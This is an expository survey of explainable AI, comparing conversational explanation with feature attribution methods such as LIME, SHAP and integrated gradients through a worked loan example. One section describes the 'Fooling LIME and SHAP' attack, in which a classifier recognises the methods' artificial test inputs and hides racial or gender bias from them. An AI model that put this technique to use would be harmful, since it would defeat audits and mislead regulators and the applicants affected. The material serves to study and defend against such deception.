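# Explaining AI decisions by dialogue with the user and by feature attribution

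## Two ways of explaining an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) attribute the recent interest in it to two developments. Models with many layers have become opaque even to experts, while their predictions affect people's lives in medicine and the courts. European data-protection rules also give citizens a claim to transparency when an algorithm makes a decision about them. Researchers have responded with methods that calculate what influenced a decision and with systems that let people discuss it.

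Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a model scores her application. The bank shows her a chart with one bar for each item in the application, such as her income or her existing debts. The length and direction of each bar show how far that item pushed the score up or down. Her debts have the longest bar, and it points towards refusal, so she knows what weighed most. But the chart does not show what a change would do. She cannot tell whether paying off half the debt would have been enough, and she may not realise that the chart leaves this open. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a typical mistake in which a reader correctly picks out the most important items but wrongly concludes that raising one that counted against her would improve the result.

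In an explanation by dialogue, the user can respond to what the program tells her. Suppose an applicant asks why a bank refused her, and the program cites her debts. She objects that she repaid a third of them in the spring. The program reruns the model with the corrected figure and reports that the bank would still refuse her. It then asks whether she wants to know what would have reversed the decision or whether she doubts that debts should count so heavily, and its next explanation depends on her reply.

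Part of this exchange already ran on a small voice device in 2018. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe Glass-Box, a loan explainer they demonstrated at an AI conference and a public science festival. Visitors chose one of ten fictional applicants by scanning a printed card, and could correct the details by voice or in a chat window ("I am 27 years old, not 45"). "Why?" produced the shortest set of changes that would have turned a bad credit score into a good one. "Why despite?" excluded a feature the visitor named from those changes, and "Why given?" required one to be included. "What if?" let the visitor propose a change and learn the result. The user asks all of these questions, whereas in the imagined exchange above the program also asks one.

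The explained model is the bank's scoring program. It takes in features, which are items of information about a case, and returns a prediction, such as a score, a category, or a yes or no. The explanandum is whatever needs explaining, for instance why this loan was refused. The dialogue model is the language model or simpler program that talks with the applicant. It is often separate software placed in front of the explained model, but the two may be the same, as when someone asks a chatbot why it gave its last answer. Researchers often call the person who receives the explanation the explainee, though "user" is plainer.

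A post-hoc explanation is calculated after the model has made its prediction, without changing the model. Its advantage, as Sokol and Flach point out, is that developers can choose any model, whereas the alternative is to use one simple enough to read directly. Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, and the bar chart shows those numbers. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, for example, "Had you earned twice as much, you would have got the loan."

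### Four degrees of interaction

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, distinguishes showing the user an explanation once from explaining iteratively in response to the user's feedback. This distinction is too coarse for judging experiments on dialogue, because it puts a web page with three buttons in the same category as a good tutor. It is more useful to distinguish four degrees of interaction.

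A static explanation is a fixed chart, report or text that the user cannot question. The applicant gets the bar chart in the post.

In a menu-based dialogue, users pick questions from a fixed list, such as "What counted most against me?" or "What would have changed the result?" If the list doesn't cover what puzzles them, they can't ask about it.

Free-form dialogue lets the user ask questions in her own words and follow up on the answers. For example, a user who was refused a loan might write that her sister earns less but got the loan, and ask what the difference is. After reading the answer, she might ask whether this means that age matters.

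Co-construction is a dialogue in which the user and the system both shape what is explained and how, and the system adapts as the user's understanding changes. For example, if the system infers from a user's follow-up question that she sees her score as a judgment of her honesty, it stops giving figures and asks what she thinks the score measures.

A chat interface can hide whether a system can hold a free-form dialogue or only answer a fixed set of questions. Glass-Box accepted ordinary speech but could answer only a handful of question types, which made it closer to a menu. Zhang and colleagues claim in *Conversational Explanations* (2025) that theirs is the first system able to hold free-form conversations about static explanations. If they are right, this degree of interaction is very recent, and older results on "conversational" explanation mostly concern more limited exchanges.

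Free-form dialogue and co-construction also differ more than they seem to. In a free-form exchange, the user has to work out for herself what she hasn't understood, and people are often bad at that. Co-construction moves some of this work to the explainer. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, divide it into monitoring, which means watching for signs of what the other party has understood, and scaffolding, which means fitting the help to what that party can currently follow. They instructed a language model to do both and found that it did so only in part, on topics unrelated to AI decisions (a board game, black holes and sleep). Rohlfing and colleagues add that the explanandum, the thing to be explained, becomes a "moving target". For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her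 may turn out to need an explanation of what a credit score is.

### From expert systems to chat interfaces

Explanation by question and answer is older than feature attribution. In the 1970s, a physician using MYCIN, a Stanford program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, could type "why" when the program requested information and see the rule it was trying to apply. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s largely aimed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. This worked because people had written the rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and contains no such rules to display. Feature attribution methods such as LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) can still explain its decisions, because they calculate the contributions of individual features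 without needing anything human-readable inside the model.

The case for treating explanation as a social process came partly from outside computer science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a review of the social sciences, Tim Miller considered what follows if explanation is a kind of conversation. Among others, he drew on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who had set out formal rules for how explanatory dialogues begin, which moves each party may make, what counts as success, and when to stop. Walton's rules allow a dialogue to end on practical grounds, because a user could otherwise keep requesting explanations forever. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) applied the idea of explanation as conversation to machine learning and recommended always treating the generation of an explanation as an interactive process. The framework of co-construction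 followed in 2020.

Chat interfaces have multiplied since 2023. ConvXAI, which Hua Shen and colleagues published that year, gave people writing scientific papers several kinds of explanation through conversation, and newer systems use a large language model to interpret the user's question. But Bertrand and colleagues, who reviewed 48 empirical studies of interactive explanations in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reported that static explanations were still more common and that the evidence for the benefits of interaction was unclear. According to *ReasonX* (2026), which presents an interactive method, few explanation methods have interactivity built in even now.

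### Content and process

Attribution and dialogue are different kinds of things, since an attribution is a set of numbers about one prediction and a dialogue is a process that needs content to convey. That content often includes attributions.

The first chat system that Xuan and colleagues built answers some questions with feature attributions. Its users play applicants for a higher credit-card limit and type questions. A language model identifies what kind of information each question needs and selects a tool from a fixed set. If a user asks which features contributed most, the language model selects SHAP, which the software runs on the model being explained. Other questions lead to counterfactuals, or to curves that plot how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The researchers deliberately prevented the language model from generating the explanatory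 values itself. An applicant who asks about the biggest factor in her refusal therefore gets the same attributions in conversation that a chart could have shown her.

Glass-Box holds a dialogue without using attributions. It takes its counterfactuals directly from the decision tree that makes the predictions, so its explanations are not post-hoc. A chatbot that explains its own answer in fluent prose may use no separate explanation method. A user can also influence an attribution without a conversation. Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph of a dog, which LIME divides into patches before calculating how much each one contributed to the prediction. The automatic patches follow edges of colour and may cut across an ear or a tail. If the user merges them into parts that are meaningful to her, LIME can calculate the contributions of those parts instead.

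Sokol and Flach use such cases to distinguish an interactive system from an interactive explanation. Swapping one chart for another, or moving a slider along a plot, changes only the presentation. They count the explanation itself as interactive only when the user can alter its content, by ruling out a feature or redrawing the patches. A chat system that only fetches ready-made charts on request would not meet this test, however natural its language.

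A study might give one group a SHAP chart and another a chat assistant that can also produce counterfactuals. If the second group understands the model better, the study cannot show whether the conversation or the counterfactuals caused the difference. To test the effect of dialogue, a researcher has to give both groups access to the same content.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, think the field has drawn the wrong lesson from this separability. They write that much work on conversational explanation still treats conversation "primarily as a delivery mechanism for explanations". They trace this habit to a general assumption in XAI that a good explanation is good because of its content and its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches how the model actually behaves. On that view, people will understand the correct information once it is presented legibly. This suited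 dashboards and reports, but people now meet many AI systems in conversation, where they interrupt, rephrase their questions, or come back days later and expect the system to remember. Mathur and Desai argue that timing, tone, pacing, persona, the repair of misunderstandings and the history of the exchange then shape what a person takes from the same facts. They want researchers to study the whole sequence of turns as the unit of explanation, and to evaluate explanations within the conversations where they occur rather than asking participants to rate them in isolation.

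The way an explanation is delivered always has some effect on what the user learns from it, as an example from Mathur and Desai shows. A chart of a patient's risk of returning to hospital might include the entry "prior admissions = +0.78". A system might put this into words as "Your past hospital visits were the strongest factor in this prediction." Mathur and Desai regard such translation as a first step towards dialogue. The sentence is easier to read but omits the number, so the patient can no longer tell how much stronger this factor was than the next.

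The paper is a position piece, self-described as a provocation, and reports no experiment. It relies on three scenarios assembled from earlier research, which don't all support its argument equally well. In one, Margaret, who is 72, uses a medication app that flags a worrying pattern. When she asks why, the app lists her average blood pressure, how often she reported fatigue and an adherence score of 61%. She reads it twice, puts the phone down and never raises it with her doctor. The paper blames the lack of adaptation more than the jargon. But it concedes that the jargon may have confused her, and a plainly worded static note might have served her just as well.

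The case of Kimi, a student, better supports Mathur and Desai's view. She gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times because she misreads which term to isolate, and the tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation each time. No single explanation, however well written, fits every student's mistake, so someone has to find out what hers is. But the scenario is about teaching algebra, and Mathur and Desai leave others to test whether the lesson carries over to explaining a model's prediction.

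David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. This answer satisfies him. Mathur and Desai hope for explanations much like this one, but they recognize that David cannot tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to construct a reason afterwards. He also has less reason to check the explanation when it closely fits what he said earlier.

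## How feature attribution works and what it leaves out

David's travel assistant gave him a reason but no calculation he could check. A feature attribution is a calculation based on running the model being explained on inputs that differ from the real input. The woman the bank refused is again the example, this time with invented numbers.

A bank's model scores applicants between 0 and 1 on three features (income, debt and credit history), and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.30. A feature attribution compares her with a baseline, which can be one reference input or a distribution of them. The bank chooses a typical customer who scores 0.70 as the baseline. It can then run the model on hypothetical applicants who have some of her values and some of the baseline customer's.

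| Features that take her values | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none (the baseline customer) | 0.70 | approve |
| income | 0.60 | approve |
| debt | 0.60 | approve |
| history | 0.65 | approve |
| income and debt | 0.35 | refuse |
| income and history | 0.55 | approve |
| debt and history | 0.55 | approve |
| all three (the refused applicant) | 0.30 | refuse |

Her income alone lowers the model's output by 0.10, and so does her debt alone, but together they lower it by 0.35. The extra 0.15 is an interaction, because a large debt matters more when income is small. An attribution has only three numbers here, with no separate one for the interaction, so the 0.15 has to be included in those three.

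### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain a complicated model by imitating it with a simple one near a single input. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs.

The analyst first describes the input by components that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph. LIME switches off random selections of these components, runs the explained model on every variant and records the output. It then gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The fit minimises

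$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where f is the explained model, g the linear stand-in, x the original input, z a variant, and z′ the list of components still present in that variant. D measures distance, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight falls off. LIME also caps the number of components in the result so that a person can read it. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop, whereas a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

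Each weight in g is how much the stand-in's output changes when that component is present. For the refused applicant, switching a feature off can mean giving it the baseline customer's value. If all eight rows of the table count equally, the best linear fit gives debt a weight of −0.175. If her own row and the three rows that differ from it in one feature count for nearly everything, debt's weight is −0.25. Both are correct fits to the same model, and which one the analyst gets depends on the chosen σ.

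A rough fit can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the headers, which people could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

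Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, also named cases where it must fail. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can express that rule. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear approximation will fit well, though the analyst can use LIME to measure the fit and report it to the user. They thought LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this, arguing that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

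### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number per feature. They found the best such sum in game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. In an attribution, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

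To calculate a Shapley value by hand, one starts with the baseline customer's form, replaces its entries with the refused applicant's one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. Three features can be replaced in six different orders.

| Order of replacement | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, history | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| income, history, debt | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
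| debt, income, history | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| debt, history, income | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| history, income, debt | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| history, debt, income | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Average** | **−0.175** | **−0.175** | **−0.05** |

Between income and debt, whichever comes later bears the whole interaction. Averaging over the orders therefore splits the 0.15 in half, and debt ends up with −0.10 of its own plus −0.075 as its share. In general, for n features,

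$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. For debt, S can be empty (one third of the orders), income (one sixth), history (one sixth) or both (one third), which gives ⅓(−0.10) + ⅙(−0.25) + ⅙(−0.10) + ⅓(−0.25) = −0.175.

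The three values add up to −0.40, exactly the change from 0.70 to 0.30. This property is called completeness, or local accuracy in Lundberg and Lee's paper. They also require consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are. If absent features must also get zero, only the Shapley values divide the total among the features in a way that meets all these conditions. LIME's usual settings, which Lundberg and Lee call heuristic, do not produce Shapley values. In the loan example, the narrow LIME fit gives weights of −0.25, −0.25 and −0.05, which add up to −0.55 and so overshoot the change by 0.15.

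SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies this to real models, which raises two practical difficulties. First, the amount of computation grows quickly, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression with one particular set of weights recovers the Shapley values, so software can estimate them from a sample of combinations. Second, most models cannot run with an entry missing, so SHAP replaces missing entries with an average over other people's data. It starts from the model's average prediction instead of a single customer's score.

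There are two ways to take that average, and they can give different attributions. The analyst can draw the missing entries from the data regardless of the known ones, which may create unrealistic applicants, such as one with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The analyst can also draw them only from people who resemble the applicant in the known entries, but then a postcode that the model never uses can receive credit because it helps to predict income. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another.

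For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Someone with exactly average debt therefore gets a zero for debt, however heavily the model weights it. A zero means that the applicant does not differ from the baseline in a way that moved the score, but the model may still use the feature.

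### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, attribution takes less computation if it uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when one feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature network to show that the gradient at the input itself is a poor attribution. The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 caused the entire change in output.

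Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the software calculates the slope for feature i at 20 to 300 points on the straight line between the two inputs, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the change in feature i between the two inputs. For the flat-topped network, the slope is 1 along half the line and 0 along the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct attribution, 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Two networks that give identical outputs for all inputs also get identical attributions, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

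The eight scores in the loan table do not determine the model's output between those points. Suppose the model follows the simplest formula that fits them, 0.70 − 0.10i − 0.10d − 0.05h − 0.15id, where i, d and h run from 0 (the baseline customer's value) to 1 (hers). Along the straight line from the baseline to her, i, d and h all equal α, so the slope for debt is −0.10 − 0.15α. This averages −0.175, the same as the Shapley value for debt.

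The two methods can also give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between them, where the first number is always the smaller one, so it gives that number all the credit. The Shapley calculation raises one number at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both have risen, so each gets half the credit. Both methods satisfy completeness, so that property can't decide between them, and the researchers call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

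### Compared with whom, and what if

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with a customer who has her income but the previous baseline customer's debt and history. That customer scores 0.60, so income now gets 0, debt gets −0.25 and history gets −0.05. Income and debt contributed equally under the old baseline, but debt now accounts for most of the refusal, even though the model and the decision are the same. Both charts are correct, but the first shows why she scored less than a typical customer, and the second shows why she scored less than someone with her income. Readers need to know the baseline to tell which comparison they are looking at.

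Image models have the same problem in a less obvious form. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the distance from baseline to input and the accumulated slopes. The usual baseline is a black image, which puts black pixels at a distance of zero, so the black patches on a dog's coat get zero attribution however much the network relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the prediction is neutral. They think the black image qualifies for photographs, but there is no such obvious candidate for loans.

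Even with the baseline printed under the chart, the applicant may wrongly conclude that paying off her debt would be pointless. With the baseline customer's debt and her own income and history, she would score 0.55 and the bank would approve her. But the chart shows that debt lowered her score by 0.175, and adding that to her 0.30 gives 0.475, which is still a refusal.

The interaction between income and debt causes the gap. The Shapley value assigns half of this interaction to debt, but resetting her debt removes all of it. The resulting gain is 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from the debt itself and 0.15 from its combination with a low income. Resetting her income instead would also bring her to 0.55. Two gains of 0.25 would bring her to 0.80, but resetting both brings her only to 0.65 because the interaction can be removed only once. No set of three fixed numbers can correctly describe all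 of these changes, but one more run of the model can calculate any of them, and a dialogue system can do that run when she asks a follow-up question.

A score of 0.55 is still only a fact about the model. In reality, she may have to sell the car she drives to work to pay off the debt, and then her income would change too. Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect as what happens when someone intervenes on a feature from outside. Most attribution methods calculate associations relative to a reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

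An attribution may also fail to show whether a feature is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* draws on analyses by Kindermans, Wilming and their colleagues of suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model correct distortions in another feature. Suppose the bank's income figures are too high for everyone who applied in December, when employers pay bonuses. The month of application is unrelated to repayment, but a good model will use it to correct the income figure. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to such variables. This correctly reflects the model's use of the month, but a reader could wrongly conclude that December applicants are bad risks.

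### Disagreement between methods and between models

Each attribution score depends on many choices, so different methods are likely to disagree at times. Krishna and colleagues tested this in 2022 with six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

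Experiments cannot easily show which attribution is right. A common test is to delete the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the network's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that it may drop only because the network has never seen a picture with holes in it. They could not devise a test that would distinguish a bad attribution from a strange model or an artefact of the altered data, so they relied on axioms instead. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

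They therefore ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the heatmap or ranking. Their survey, from July 2026, ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It builds on five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path the calculation follows, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity a method passes back through the layers of a network. Only the first two matter much for the bank's chart. The bank would have to state that absent entries take the values of a baseline customer, and say who that customer is. This would take little effort and prevent some confusion, but the applicant who worked out 0.475 knew her baseline and was misled anyway.

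Attributions can differ between models even when the method stays the same. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compares models that differ only in the random seed used in training. All of them were accurate, but their attributions correlated at only 0.52 on average. The paper treats this as a failing of attribution methods and cites implementation invariance. That seems too harsh, since the property concerns networks with identical outputs on every possible input, and two accurate networks need not meet that condition. If they rely on different parts of the signal, faithful attributions ought to differ. The result does undermine the hope of learning about hearts from a single network's attributions. The paper also points out that a cardiologist who sees a bright patch over the T-wave, a bump in the trace after each beat, can't tell whether the wave's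 timing, height or shape mattered.

The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this holds generally for features that rise and fall together. Suppose income and savings are so closely linked that one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on savings. A ranking that stays the same across runs must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked. The four-line proof applies to any attribution method.

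### Manipulation and sanity checks

A dishonest bank could exploit the made-up applicants that LIME and SHAP rely on. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs that look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a classifier around it. The classifier decides by race or gender alone when given a real person's data, but switches to a harmless rule when the detector recognises an artificial input. Because LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule, their explanations can make an extremely biased classifier look unbiased. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on data about criminal defendants, crime in communities, and German loan applicants. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack requires a dishonest developer, so it is little evidence against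 charts from an honest one, but regulators have to consider both.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues questioned whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. A saliency map is an attribution for images that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Because a network stores what it has learned in its parameters, they reasoned that replacing those parameters with random numbers should change the map. A second test compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which leave it nothing sensible to learn. As *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including the popular guided backpropagation, hardly depended on the model or its training data. Their maps looked convincing, presumably because they traced the outlines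 of objects in the picture.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to the 2018 work, shows that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. If a picture contains one object in the middle, a sensible map and an edge detector will highlight much the same pixels. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test because its maps highlighted the object each network used and differed clearly from its maps for a random network. The 2018 conclusion about that method therefore does not hold in general. The test is still a sensible minimum, because a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain it, but a map that passes may still be wrong.

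### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that mistakes like the applicant's with 0.475 are inherent in a large class of attribution methods. The proof concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near one input, such as whether a higher income would raise the score, or whether the score reacts to income at all.

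The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's success by two probabilities: sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity, the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. For every rule by which the user might turn attributions into answers, they prove that

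$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

when both are taken at their worst over all the models in question. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin does just as well.

Suppose a model's score depends only on income, and is 0.70 at the baseline income and 0.30 at the applicant's. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, −0.40, regardless of the scores at incomes in between. The score could be rising, falling or flat around the applicant's income, and the attribution would be the same. The proof for models with more features uses the same idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away to give the attribution any desired value.

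This result requires features that vary continuously around the input, a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and a family of possible models rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks of moderate size are. It does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It also concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that every SHAP chart is misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues found a family of one-feature curves, too simple for the main theorem to cover, in which a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models.

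The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, doesn't help with these questions. Other papers have misdescribed this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since feature attribution might work better on trained networks than on the models constructed for a proof. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and took 20 test examples from each dataset. To find the correct answer for each feature, they changed it by up to 10% of its range and observed the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case, both at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and at showing whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes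 did much better on the tables. On the images every method was near chance, which is less surprising given that each feature was a single pixel.

SHAP measures the distance from a baseline, while these tests are of small local changes. That difference would be enough to defend SHAP if people used it only to measure distance from a baseline, but they also use it to draw other conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. People could use that interpretation to decide who may join a trial.

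The theorems come with a remedy, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims that they offer no clear way forward. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, they try n random values of it near the input and look for a change in output larger than some ε. If the output never changes faster than a known rate L, and the search covers a range of width δ, the chance of missing a real effect is at most

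$$\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the test never raises a false alarm. The price is the number of runs. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, about 20,000 runs suffice to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. The refused applicant is luckier, because her question about debt takes one run.

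*Sum-of-Parts* instead proposes attributing to groups of features. It proves that when features are correlated, individual attributions can fail even for very simple functions, and that grouped attributions can avoid this. In the loan example, income and debt as one group get −0.35 and history gets −0.05. Adding the group's 0.35 back to 0.30 gives 0.65, exactly what the model returns when income and debt are both reset. However, the chart no longer separates her debt from her income, and she may be able to change only one of them.

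### How people read attributions

All of this assumes that people can read the charts. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, investigated how people read them. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while guessing a model's predictions, and then ran an online experiment with 335 people, not counting another 165 who failed a comprehension test of the interface. The task was forward simulation, in which the user sees a case and predicts the model's output. The cases concerned a person's income bracket, a type of forest or the quality of a wine, each with five features and two possible answers.

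One group saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one answer or the other. Another saw each feature's importance but not its direction, and a third saw no explanation. In each of two sessions, everyone practised on ten cases with feedback and was then tested on 36 cases. The two explanation groups saw explanations for only half of the test cases. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows.

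| Training and test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions, shown at test | 86 | 95 | 84 |
| Importance only, shown at test | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Signed attributions, hidden at test | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Importance only, hidden at test | 74 | 59 | 69 |
| Never saw an explanation | 68 | 58 | 61 |

While signed bars are on the screen, they help participants guess the model's prediction. Students who thought aloud said they added up the bars on each side and chose the side with the longer total, often looking only at the biggest bars. But the software had calculated the bars from the prediction that participants were supposed to guess, so adding them up nearly gives the answer. The 95% for forests came with SHAP, whose completeness property means that the bars and the starting value add up exactly to the prediction.

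How well people perform without the attribution bars is a better test of their understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that participants who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed those who had not, and take this as a sign of lasting learning. Their tables give little support for that. Only one of the six comparisons is statistically significant (importance-only training on the wine data), and on the forest data the group trained with signed attributions did slightly worse than the group with no explanations.

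People read the bars in more varied ways when the bars don't show a direction. Some students recalled earlier cases that had similar values on the most important features. Others tried to work out the missing directions from experience. One looked for patterns in the bars and concluded that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, without considering how much of either the wine contained. Another gave up on the explanation because it "didn't really make sense". Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated how common these strategies were among online participants by fitting a computer model of each one to their answers. By this indirect measure, between 22% and 35% of those shown importance bars ignored them.

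Participants in the experiment did not have to say what would happen if a feature changed. Adding up the bars is a valid way to recover a prediction, and someone who has learned to do it will naturally subtract a bar to predict the effect of a change, as the refused applicant did to get 0.475.

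## What it means to build an explanation jointly

The refused applicant worked out 0.475 alone with her chart, so nobody could tell her she had misread it. A bank clerk with her would probably have heard her say that paying off her debt was pointless, and could have corrected her. Rohlfing and colleagues offer a theory of what the clerk does in such a conversation, and want AI systems to do it too.

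### What earlier work left out

In their view, researchers have mostly treated the user as passive. They took a good explanation to be an accurate and complete description of the system, and assumed that the user would understand it and know what to do next. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes a tool that explained even less, which the Swedish public employment service introduced in 2020. It uses a neural network to predict whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months, and recommends what support to give. Caseworkers saw ten factors that had influenced each assessment, such as the jobseeker's city, but not how each one counted. One caseworker complained of not understanding "what tilts the scale if you get a no". A bar chart showing how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction would have addressed that complaint, so the case does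 not show that an explanation has to be a conversation. But a caseworker who must defend the recommendation would still want to know different things from a jobseeker who must decide what to do next.

Rohlfing and colleagues also think that the field takes too narrow a view of the social side of explaining. Many researchers have tried to personalise explanations by having the system record the user's expertise, role or personality and pick an explanation to match. Such a profile is a partner model, an estimate of what the other party knows and needs, but the system fills it in beforehand and doesn't update it. Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, a report on a research meeting in Japan, object to sorting users into groups for the same reason. The resulting explanation suits a target group but cannot adapt during the exchange. A bank might file the applicant under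 "no technical background" and send her a shorter chart with plainer labels. She would still have subtracted the bar, while someone else in the same category might not have.

The remaining fault is that researchers assess understanding as if there were only one kind. A driver understands what a car's pedals are for, while a mechanic understands how its engine works. Rohlfing and colleagues imagine an algorithm advising a jobseeker to take a very unusual combination of courses. She may want a justification so that she can challenge the advice, or she may accept it and want to know how to proceed. Once she has learned something about the line of work it points to, such as health services, she may have questions she could not have asked at the start.

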